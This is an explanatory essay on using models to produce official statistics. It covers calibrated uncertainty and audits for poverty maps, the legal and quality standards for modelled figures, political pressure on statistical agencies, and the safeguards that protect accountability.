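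The method needs a calibration set, which is a group of measured cases that the model has never seen. With 99 villages and a target of 90 per cent, it works as follows:

1. For each village, calculate how far the true score lies outside the model's interval. The number is negative if the score is inside.
2. Sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
3. Add that number to both ends of every new interval. If it is 4, an interval of 20 to 40 becomes 16 to 44.

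If a new village is drawn in the same way as the 99, its number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the others, in which case the village's true score lies inside the widened interval. This holds for any model, however bad, although a bad model will get very wide intervals.

The 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. With any one set of 99 villages, the true success rate will usually be between 84 and 96 per cent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to between 88 and 92 per cent.

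### Surveying only the doubtful places

A ministry can use the intervals to decide where it needs interviewers. A neighbourhood counts as poor if its whole interval is below the poverty line, and as not poor if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the line, the model leaves the neighbourhood unclassified, and the ministry can send interviewers there.

With ordinary calibrated intervals, the model abstained for two-thirds of neighbourhoods. Those intervals guard against every kind of error, including irrelevant ones such as underestimating the wealth of a rich neighbourhood. Pettersson and colleagues developed a version that guards only against putting a neighbourhood on the wrong side of the line. They set the lower end of the intervals so that at most 5 per cent of the truly poor calibration neighbourhoods would be wrongly placed above the line. They set the upper end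 in a similar way, using neighbourhoods above the line.

| Method | Poor neighbourhoods classed as above the line (%) | Others classed as below the line (%) | Neighbourhoods classified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best prediction | 20.1 | 13.3 | 100 |
| Model's own intervals | 2.7 | 0.4 | 46.5 |
| Ordinary conformal intervals | 0.9 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Conformal intervals for the poverty line | 5.0 | 5.0 | 69.3 |

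The new version kept both error rates at 5 per cent and still classified 69 per cent of neighbourhoods. Those rates include the neighbourhoods it left unclassified, but do not count them as errors. Of the neighbourhoods it did classify, it got about 7 per cent wrong.

The next step is a procedure for handing out aid, called SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control). The ministry first chooses the largest share of poor neighbourhoods it is willing to miss. SAFE gives nothing to neighbourhoods confidently predicted to be above the line, pays those confidently predicted to be below it, and sends interviewers to the rest. It uses the calibration data to estimate how readily to pay without a visit so that the most money is left for each eligible neighbourhood.

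Pettersson and colleagues simulated this in 17 countries with surveys completed after 2020, using models trained only on other countries. Each country's poorest quarter of neighbourhoods was eligible for aid. For every permitted exclusion rate between 0 and 30 per cent, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient on average than surveying everyone, sharing the money equally or using ordinary conformal intervals. As the permitted rate rose, SAFE came close to what a ministry could deliver if it knew in advance which neighbourhoods were eligible.

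The simulations make surveys look very expensive, however. Visiting a neighbourhood costs 100 and the total budget is 100 per neighbourhood, so a full survey would use up all the money. If the ministry accepts missing 5 per cent of poor neighbourhoods, surveying the rest leaves about 21 for each one it pays. Dividing the budget equally without a survey would give each about 105, and knowing exactly which neighbourhoods are poor would give each at least 400. With a budget ten times as large, a full survey would cost a tenth of the money, and avoiding visits could raise payments by at most about 11 per cent. The budget also leaves out the cost of the calibration survey.

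SAFE also treats all poor neighbourhoods alike, so missing one with a score of 2 counts the same as missing one with a score of 19. Pettersson and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the poorest.

### What breaks the guarantee

These guarantees require the measured and unmeasured cases to be exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled the two groups together, nobody could tell from the data which cases came from which group. A random audit sample of today's population meets this condition, at least on the day of the interviews.

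An old survey generally does not keep the estimates reliable. Pettersson and colleagues published a map of predicted wealth across Africa in 2021, with an interval for each square. Their calibration data came from villages surveyed in various earlier years, so they describe the intervals as illustrative and do not promise that 90 per cent of them contain the true value.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) measures how much accuracy is lost in two real cases. The first is electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time did so only 85.2 per cent of the time, because the transfers became harder to predict in the middle of the period. When the researchers shuffled the dates, which removes drift, the rate was 89.9 per cent. With the dates in their original order, giving recent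 observations more weight raised the rate from 85.2 to 89.0 per cent, but that remedy needs a steady supply of recent measurements.

The second case concerns place instead of time. The researchers calibrated predictions of the 2020 American election on counties in the Eastern time zone and applied them to the rest of the country. Only 74.3 per cent of the intervals contained the actual result. Giving more weight to counties with similar populations raised this to between 82 and 84 per cent. A ministry that calibrates a poverty map in the districts its interviewers can reach, then uses it in a war zone, takes the same risk with places that differ more than these counties do.

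An economic shock can mislead even people who test their models carefully. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a competition to predict poverty from household surveys that lacked consumption data. Participants could check their models against results from 2015 to 2018, but the final test used data from 2022, after the pandemic. The models often implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. Nearly half of the participants also failed to submit their own best model, because another had looked better on the earlier results.

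World Bank researchers explain that predictors such as housing, education and household size barely change when incomes suddenly fall, so a better algorithm would not help. A small audit of consumption in 2022 would have helped, because it would have directly measured the error in that year's estimates.

Refusals can bias an audit just as they can any other survey. Suppose 140 of 200 selected households answer, and the model's estimates are on average 3 points too high for them and 8 points too high for the 60 that refuse. The average error across all 200 is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8, or 4.5 points. The ministry subtracts only 3, so its corrected figure is still 1.5 points too high, and the standard error of about 0.85 does not reflect this bias. Repeat visits to the 60 that refused would be a better use of money than adding 60 willing households.

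Policy feedback also breaks exchangeability. If a ministry audits a phone-based score in January and starts paying people by that score in February, the audit measured errors among people who had no reason to game it. The ministry needs a new audit after the programme has changed people's behaviour.

SAFE's follow-up interviews decide who gets aid, so households have a reason to hide possessions such as a television. The interviews also cover only places where the model was unsure, so they miss neighbourhoods that it confidently but wrongly excluded. The ministry therefore still needs a separate random sample for the next calibration.

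### Designing an audit

Neither the AI model nor an official whose budget depends on the result should choose which cases interviewers check, because either could steer them towards cases where the predictions are good. A statistical office can draw the sample at random and keep the list secret until the predictions are final. It should also keep the audited cases out of the model's training data, or at least test each case with a version of the model that was not trained on it.

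Places can be randomly selected for measurement with unequal chances, as long as every chance is known and above zero. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, notes that weighting by these chances keeps the correction unbiased even when neighbouring places have similar errors. If the chances are unequal and unknown, the corrected estimate can still contain an error that the margin of error doesn't include. Shirota also shows that a correction can get the average right but still distort a relationship, such as how wealth changes with altitude.

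*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* tests using interviews to collect training labels where the model's predictions are least certain. Even if this improves the model, the resulting sample cannot be used to audit it if cases with confident predictions have no chance of being selected.

Neglected groups need more than their proportional share of the interviews. In another invented country, one household in ten lives in a remote area. The model puts remote households 12 points too high and all others 2 points too high, so its average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12, or 3 points. Subtracting 3 points from every estimate corrects the national figure, but remote households still look 9 points too rich, and the comparison between the groups is still wrong by 10 points. Mozer shows that auditing more households does not reduce this kind of error if the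 analyst applies one correction to everyone.

The ministry therefore has to estimate each group's error separately. The table shows the standard errors of these estimates if the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points within each group.

| Division of 200 audits | National average | Remote households |
|---|---|---|
| 180 elsewhere, 20 remote | 0.71 | 2.2 |
| 100 elsewhere, 100 remote | 0.91 | 1.0 |

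Oversampling remote households makes the national figure a little less precise and the figure for those households more than twice as precise. Prediction intervals also need enough measurements from small groups. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that 90 per cent intervals can contain the true value for everyone in a large group and miss it for everyone in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Calibrating each group separately fixes this, but it requires a calibration set for each group.

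Interviewers also have to measure the quantity the policy is about. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) compared an index of household possessions with the share of people in poverty. The index identified only 17 of the 25 local divisions selected using the poverty rate. If the aim is to help people who cannot afford enough food, a model could pass an audit against data on possessions and still lead a government to send money to the wrong places.

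### How often, and at what cost?

How often to repeat an audit depends on how quickly the errors grow. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) uses ten years of surveys from four African countries to study proxy means tests like the one in Togo. The tests' error rates averaged 42.4 per cent with current data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Many programmes update only every five to eight years. The paper recommends updating every one to three years, based on a comparison of the cost of surveys with the cost of paying the wrong people.

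About three-quarters of the growth in errors came from outdated household records, such as those missing children born since registration. The rest came from changes in how the recorded facts relate to poverty. A ministry could therefore remove most of the added error by updating its register, but it needs new measurements of consumption to detect the rest.

Other evidence suggests that accuracy decays faster. The comparison of phone models and household surveys used an estimated loss of 9 points a year. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) found that a proxy means test in Burkina Faso was at first better than local communities at identifying poor households, but the communities were better after only one year. These rates are hard to compare because the studies measure accuracy differently, so a ministry would do better to measure its own rate of decay.

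Spreading the interviews over the year helps catch sudden changes. With 50 audits a quarter and the error spread of 10 points used above, each quarter's average error has a standard error of 1.4 points. A jump of 5 points would stand out clearly from the previous three quarters, but a drift of 1 point a year would take two years or more to notice.

The number of audits needed for a national average hardly depends on the size of the country:

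audits needed = (standard deviation of the errors / desired standard error)²

If the standard deviation is 10 points, 100 audits give a standard error of 1 point, whether the country has one million people or 100 million. At 50 dollars per interview, 200 interviews cost 10,000 dollars, or 0.25 per cent of the 4-million-dollar budget for Togo's rural payments.

That is optimistic, because travel is expensive and survey teams usually interview many households in each village. Neighbours tend to have similar errors, so each extra interview in the same village adds less. If the team visits 20 households in each of 10 villages, and the errors of neighbours have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 interviews are worth only

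200 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 69

independent ones. Somebody also has to organise the fieldwork. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent calibration survey in every region where a programme operates. A ministry whose next DHS round never takes place would have to train and send its own interviewers.

### Estimates for small areas

An audit large enough to check a national estimate is far too small to check the estimate for each district. If 200 interviews are spread evenly across 100 districts, each district gets two. If each district needs 100, the audit requires 10,000 interviews, as many as a large national survey.

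Official agencies have long dealt with this through small area estimation, which combines a few local interviews with a model fitted to the whole country. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) describes this as borrowing strength from other areas and other data. Some versions model individual households, as in the poverty maps that combine a survey with a census. Others start from each district's survey result and its sampling error:

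district estimate = w × survey result + (1 − w) × model prediction

w = model's error variance / (model's error variance + survey's sampling variance)

If 20 interviews in a district give a poverty rate of 30 per cent, the standard error is about 10 points. If the model predicts 40 per cent and its errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the weight on the interviews, w, is 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2, and the combined estimate is 38 per cent. Its standard error is about 4.5 points, less than half that of the interviews alone. With 500 interviews, w would be about 0.86, and the combined estimate would be close to the survey result.

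In a district without interviews, the estimate is just the model's prediction, and the published margin of error assumes that the model works as well there as in districts with interviews. Audit samples avoid that assumption. According to *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025), inference from a known sampling design is valid by construction, while model-based inference measures uncertainty against an assumed model.

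A ministry can combine the two methods, using small area estimation for its district figures and a national audit to check them. It would first group the districts into, say, towns, accessible countryside and remote areas. With 100 audits in each group, it would know each group's average error to within about 2 points, and could use the results to divide a budget between the groups. It still would not know the error in any single district, so it would need local interviews before cutting off one district's aid.

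## Who answers for an official number that a model produced?

Suppose a model makes a poor district look richer than it is, and the district loses its aid. The ministry can blame the company that built the model, and the company can blame the statistical office that supplied the labels. The office can reply that it never chose the cutoff for aid. Responsibility is clearer for ordinary official statistics, because a statistical office publishes the figure under its own name, explains its method and corrects mistakes in public.

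The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) sets out ten rules for statistical agencies. The UN Statistical Commission first adopted them in 1994. Under these rules, agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and publish their sources and methods. They may speak up when someone misuses their figures, and they must use individual records only for statistics.

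The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* (2009) defines professional independence as freedom from political pressure over methods, sources, and the timing and content of releases. Statistical offices usually announce release dates well in advance, so people would notice if a minister held back a bad unemployment figure until after an election.

None of these rules excludes models. The UN principles let agencies use any type of source, as long as they consider quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024), which amended the EU's statistical law, encourages agencies to combine sources, including by modelling. A modelled figure can therefore be official even if it is inaccurate.

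### Can a model meet the standard?

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has a quality framework for algorithms in official statistics. According to the International Statistical Institute, the framework's five criteria are explainability, accuracy, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. Nowcasts usually do well on the last two.

Accuracy is the hardest criterion to meet without ground truth. *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022), which contains the framework, defines accuracy as closeness to the true value and calls for an estimate of uncertainty with every final figure. It also says agencies should keep monitoring accuracy, which they can't do without a recent survey.

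Explainability means a person can understand how the inputs lead to the prediction. The framework gives the example of a system that seemed to predict pneumonia risk from X-rays but had learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine. Doctors used portable machines for the sickest patients, so the system could be correct just by identifying the machine. A wealth model could make the same mistake if most images of rich districts came from a newer satellite.

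*Guidance for Models* (2022), from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, accepts models that nobody can fully explain under certain conditions. The agency should be sure that a simpler model would not be good enough, tell users that the model cannot be fully explained, and test how changing the inputs affects the output. Like consistency checks, these tests cannot show that the estimates are right.

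A model can also meet all five criteria on average and still fail the poorest villages, as happens with shrinkage. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, argue that fairness should be a separate criterion. UNECE has since published a framework for responsible AI that includes fairness and accountability, according to The Living Library's *Responsible AI for Official Statistics Framework*.

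How well a model can meet these standards depends on who controls it.

| Requirement | Regression that the statistical office runs | Language-model agent that a company hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | Yes, including the code | Only the instructions and the sources it searched |
| Release date announced in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Same result when rerun | Yes, if the office keeps the data | Often not, because answers vary and companies retire old versions |
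| Office decides when the method changes | Yes | No |
| Known accuracy | Only with recent ground truth | Only with recent ground truth |

An office can solve some of the agent's problems by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers and saving every page the agent reads. This makes the estimate easier to reproduce, but it doesn't help anyone check whether the estimate is right.

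The 2024 EU amendments created a category called statistics under development for figures that do not meet all the usual quality criteria. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, must label the ones it publishes. The category is a sensible place for a new nowcast, but the amendments set no deadline for leaving it. An agency could keep a nowcast there for years, and ministers could come to rely on it anyway.

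### Statistics and decisions about people

A ministry can use the same model to produce statistics and to make decisions about individuals. It can average people's phone-based poverty scores to estimate a region's poverty rate, or, as Togo did, use each person's score to decide who receives payments. EU law does not let statistical offices use the personal data they hold to make decisions about individuals, so the ministry has to answer for those decisions.

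The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A model that only estimates a poverty rate is not on the high-risk list, even if a government uses the rate to divide billions of euros between regions. Village wealth maps are harder to classify. If a ministry uses a map to choose villages and pays everyone in them, the map in effect determines who gets aid, although the model never assesses a person.

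Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as record-keeping and human oversight, do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, the National Law Review reports. Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), and national authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Act's bans on certain uses, including some kinds of social scoring, also apply. Older EU data protection law restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone.

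### Political pressure in the United States

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). That morning the agency had lowered its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said the numbers were "rigged", but his administration has never presented evidence of this.

The agency revises its job figures because some employers answer late, and the later estimates are usually better. Punishing an agency for revisions gives its next head a reason to prefer methods that never lead to any, such as a nowcast that nobody compares with a survey.

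In June 2026, the Commerce Department banned noise infusion at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which it oversees. Noise infusion protects people's privacy by making small random changes to published data. Without it, the agencies can either publish less detailed statistics or withhold them, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). One argument for the ban is that noise deliberately makes some local figures slightly wrong. But the Population Association of America's *APC, APDU, COPAFS, ICPSR, and PAA Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance* (2026) warns that the result will be less privacy, less usable data or both. The department also skipped the public comment and expert review that normally come before such a change, according to participants in a discussion described in The Census Project's *Standard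 Deviations* (2026). Under the UN principles, statisticians should have chosen the method.

On 19 August 2026, the department removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy without announcing the change. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* notes that this came a day after the Census Bureau published a report making claims about non-citizen voting. The report named no authors, and a former director of the bureau said career experts had not been involved.

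The phrase "inappropriate influence" appeared ten times in the old policy and does not appear in the new one, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. The new policy has stricter rules against scientists who fabricate data, but it replaces a public annual report on complaints with confidential reports twice a year. A federal regulation, which the newsletter also describes, still requires both agencies to be impartial and gives them control of their methods and release dates, so the newsletter goes too far when it argues that political interference is now legal. But without the public report, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether officials obey the regulation. The new policy does not cover the BLS, which is part of a different department.

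### What is trust in statistics worth?

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) uses McEntarfer's dismissal to estimate what trust in the BLS is worth. Groshen ran the agency from 2013 to 2017. The estimate starts from an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal and 378.0 in the week after.

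Other news contributed to that rise. Bloom and colleagues subtracted 8.4 points for the large job revisions, based on how the index had reacted to earlier ones. They then counted news articles that mentioned uncertainty and found that 47 of 253 also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS. They therefore attributed 18.6 per cent of the remaining rise to the dismissal, which left 22.0 points.

Earlier research had linked a 90-point rise lasting a month to a 1.1 per cent fall in industrial production. The higher index lasted a week, so they scaled the effect by 12/52 and applied it to annual GDP of 31,098 billion dollars:

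lost output = (22.0 / 90) × 0.011 × (12 / 52) × 31,098 = 19.3 billion dollars

The agency's annual budget is 704 million dollars, so the loss is 27 dollars per dollar of budget, which they give as about 25. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. The last row is an additional calculation that uses their estimate of the effect on employment, 0.35 per cent, instead of their estimate for industrial production.

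| Assumption | Lost output (billion dollars) | Loss per dollar of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19.3 | 27 |
| Uncertainty lasts a month instead of a week | 83.6 | 119 |
| Dismissal caused 70 per cent of the adjusted rise | 73.2 | 104 |
| Output falls only as much as employment | 6.1 | 9 |

The last row may be closer to the truth than the first, because factory output swings more than the rest of the economy. The article count is also crude, since newspapers mention the BLS whenever they cover a weak jobs report, and one came out that day. On the other hand, the public lost only some of its trust, and the estimate leaves out many benefits of the agency's statistics.

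The figure of 25 dollars compares the damage from one political attack with a year's spending. Even if the figure is right, it does not mean that raising the agency's budget by a dollar would produce 25 dollars of benefits. The estimate therefore supports protecting the agency's independence more than increasing its budget.

### Does a model make manipulation easier to hide?

One person can falsify a model's estimate by changing a setting, whereas falsifying a large survey takes many accomplices. At the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hundreds of people handle the data behind the monthly jobs figures, and the commissioner traditionally sees the figures only after the staff have finished them.

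A minister who wants a low inflation figure may not need to falsify anything. Suppose analysts can defend 20 versions of an inflation nowcast, which differ in their training years or inputs, and the results scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the 20 will be about 0.56 points too low on average. A minister who always published the lowest could cite a respectable method every month. Choosing the version before seeing its result prevents this.

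The contrary view is that outsiders with their own data will expose a false figure, and Argentina is the best evidence for it. In early 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and employees of the statistics agency protested. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025) reports that private analysts soon estimated inflation at up to three times the official rate.

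The economist Alberto Cavallo tested Argentina's official price index by writing programs that collected prices from supermarket websites every day. Between October 2007 and March 2011, his online index showed inflation of about 20 per cent a year, while the official rate was about 8 per cent. At those rates, prices would rise 2.5-fold in five years, but payments on a bond linked to the official index would rise only 1.5-fold.

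Cavallo's evidence was convincing because the same method roughly matched the official index in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. He needed trustworthy official figures from those countries to show that online prices could measure inflation. According to MIT Sloan's *What happens when US economic data becomes unreliable*, Cavallo and Roberto Rigobon, who later founded a company that sells online price data, still say that private data can complement official statistics but not fully replace them.

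Exposure also did not stop the manipulation. The government fined private economists who published higher estimates, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina in 2013. Credible figures returned only after a new government took office in December 2015.

By then the false prices had affected other statistics. Argentina used those prices to calculate its poverty line, and the official poverty rate was below 5 per cent in 2013. The new government's first figure, in 2016, was 32 per cent, though part of the increase came from an updated method. A model trained on the false poverty figures would have reproduced the error and done well when tested against those same figures.

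Prices are also unusually easy for outsiders to check, because shops display them. Nobody can collect the unemployment rate or a remote district's poverty rate from websites, so a model could well make manipulation of those figures easier to hide, unless the agency has to publish enough for others to rerun the model. A published model can even be easier to audit than a survey, because outsiders can rerun the calculation but cannot repeat last year's interviews.

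### When a company stops sharing its data

Many nowcasts depend on data that a private company can withdraw. ADP processes pay for about a fifth of private-sector workers in the United States, and for years it gave the Federal Reserve anonymous weekly payroll data. Federal Reserve staff weighted the records with official data on employers to make them representative. Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, said in 2019 that the data would have given an earlier warning in 2008. Official figures at first showed about 750,000 jobs lost in the first eight months of 2008, but statisticians later revised the loss to 1.5 million.

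ADP stopped sharing the data with the Federal Reserve, according to press reports in autumn 2025, after a Fed governor mentioned them in a speech that August. The October shutdown soon stopped the official jobs figures as well. ADP still publishes its own employment estimates, but these do not include the underlying records that the Fed's staff would need to build and check an index themselves.

A contract could have reduced the damage by requiring a year's notice before the company withdrew, letting the central bank keep past data, and specifying what officials could reveal in public. During that year, staff could have run the old source alongside a replacement. But a company can refuse to sign or renew a contract, so a government that depends on the data may need a law.

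Under the EU's 2024 amendments, a national statistical office can demand data from a company, free of charge, if it strictly needs the data for European statistics and cannot get them another way, or if reusing them would greatly reduce the burden on businesses. If the two sides don't reach an agreement within three months, the office can set a deadline. Most small firms are exempt, and requests should normally cover non-personal data.

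The law has two weaknesses. First, when Eurostat makes the request, the maximum fine is 25,000 euros, or 50,000 for a repeat offence within three years, which is less than ADP takes in every two minutes. National governments can set their own penalties for requests by their own offices. Second, the power to demand data belongs to statistical offices, so a European central bank in the Federal Reserve's position would have to ask one of them to share what it had collected.

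### Five safeguards

The first safeguard is a fallback rule that the agency sets before any data go missing. When the BLS carried old rents forward in 2025, the result was wrong, but nobody could say officials had picked the rule to produce it. An agency can test several rules on past data and commit to the best one. It can also set a date when the fallback expires. Under the EU amendments, emergency statistical measures last at most 12 months, unless the Commission extends them for up to 12 more. A similar limit would stop an emergency nowcast from quietly replacing a survey.

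For every figure it publishes, the agency should keep the model, its settings and the exact input data so that outsiders can later find out what went wrong. The Office for Statistics Regulation recommends making code, data and documentation public by default and explaining any exceptions. Somebody outside the government should also hold a copy. After the Commerce Department took its old integrity policy off its website, Platypus Economics could compare it with the new one only because a non-profit internet archive had saved it.

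Labels tell users which values come from measurement and which from a model. The United Nations' *SDG monitoring in the AI era* (2026) asks statistical offices to make this distinction wherever people use the figures, including outside the offices' own websites. That is difficult now that many people get statistics from chatbots, which may drop footnotes and revision notes. The OECD cites a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction. A label is more likely to survive in the figure's name, such as "modelled poverty rate", than in a footnote.

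When a named official answers for a number, people know whom to hold responsible. The Office for Statistics Regulation says a chief statistician or another accountable officer should answer for everything a model produces, even when the model comes from an outside supplier. But McEntarfer was such an official, which made it easy for Trump to blame her. These officials therefore need protection from arbitrary dismissal. The preamble to the EU amendments says governments should give well-justified reasons for removing a chief statistician early.

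Finally, people need a way to appeal. When exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator set grades with a model that lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the results within days. Students could not prove the model wrong because they had never sat the exams. A family that loses aid is in a better position, because the ministry can send an interviewer to the family's home.

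Districts can also appeal. The US Census Bureau, for example, lets local governments challenge its population estimates. Appeals can correct individual estimates, but they cannot replace a random audit, because only districts whose estimates are too low have a reason to complain. Suppose the errors for equally large districts are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If every district that the model underestimates by more than 5 per cent wins a correction, the national total ends up about 1.2 per cent too high.

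### Who would enforce them?

International organisations mostly want national statistical offices to take on this work. The OECD proposed in July 2026 that the offices monitor how others reuse their figures and set standards for unofficial data that governments use in decisions. Kroese, the IMF's chief statistician, argued in November 2025 that the offices need legal protection from interference, enough money to compete for skilled staff and better access to other agencies' data. The United Nations says the existing principles are sufficient but the capacity, money and political will to apply them are missing.

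Many offices do not seem ready, judging by UN figures. In a 2021 survey, only 17 per cent of countries, and only 8 per cent of poorer ones, were satisfied with their ability to coordinate data across government and beyond. In 2025, 59 per cent of the 135 countries with a national statistical plan had fully funded it, but only 15 per cent of those in sub-Saharan Africa had. An office without money for its own surveys will probably get its models from a donor or a foreign company. It should settle who answers for the errors before anyone starts building the model, as the British guidance recommends, because it may not have the staff to find errors afterwards.
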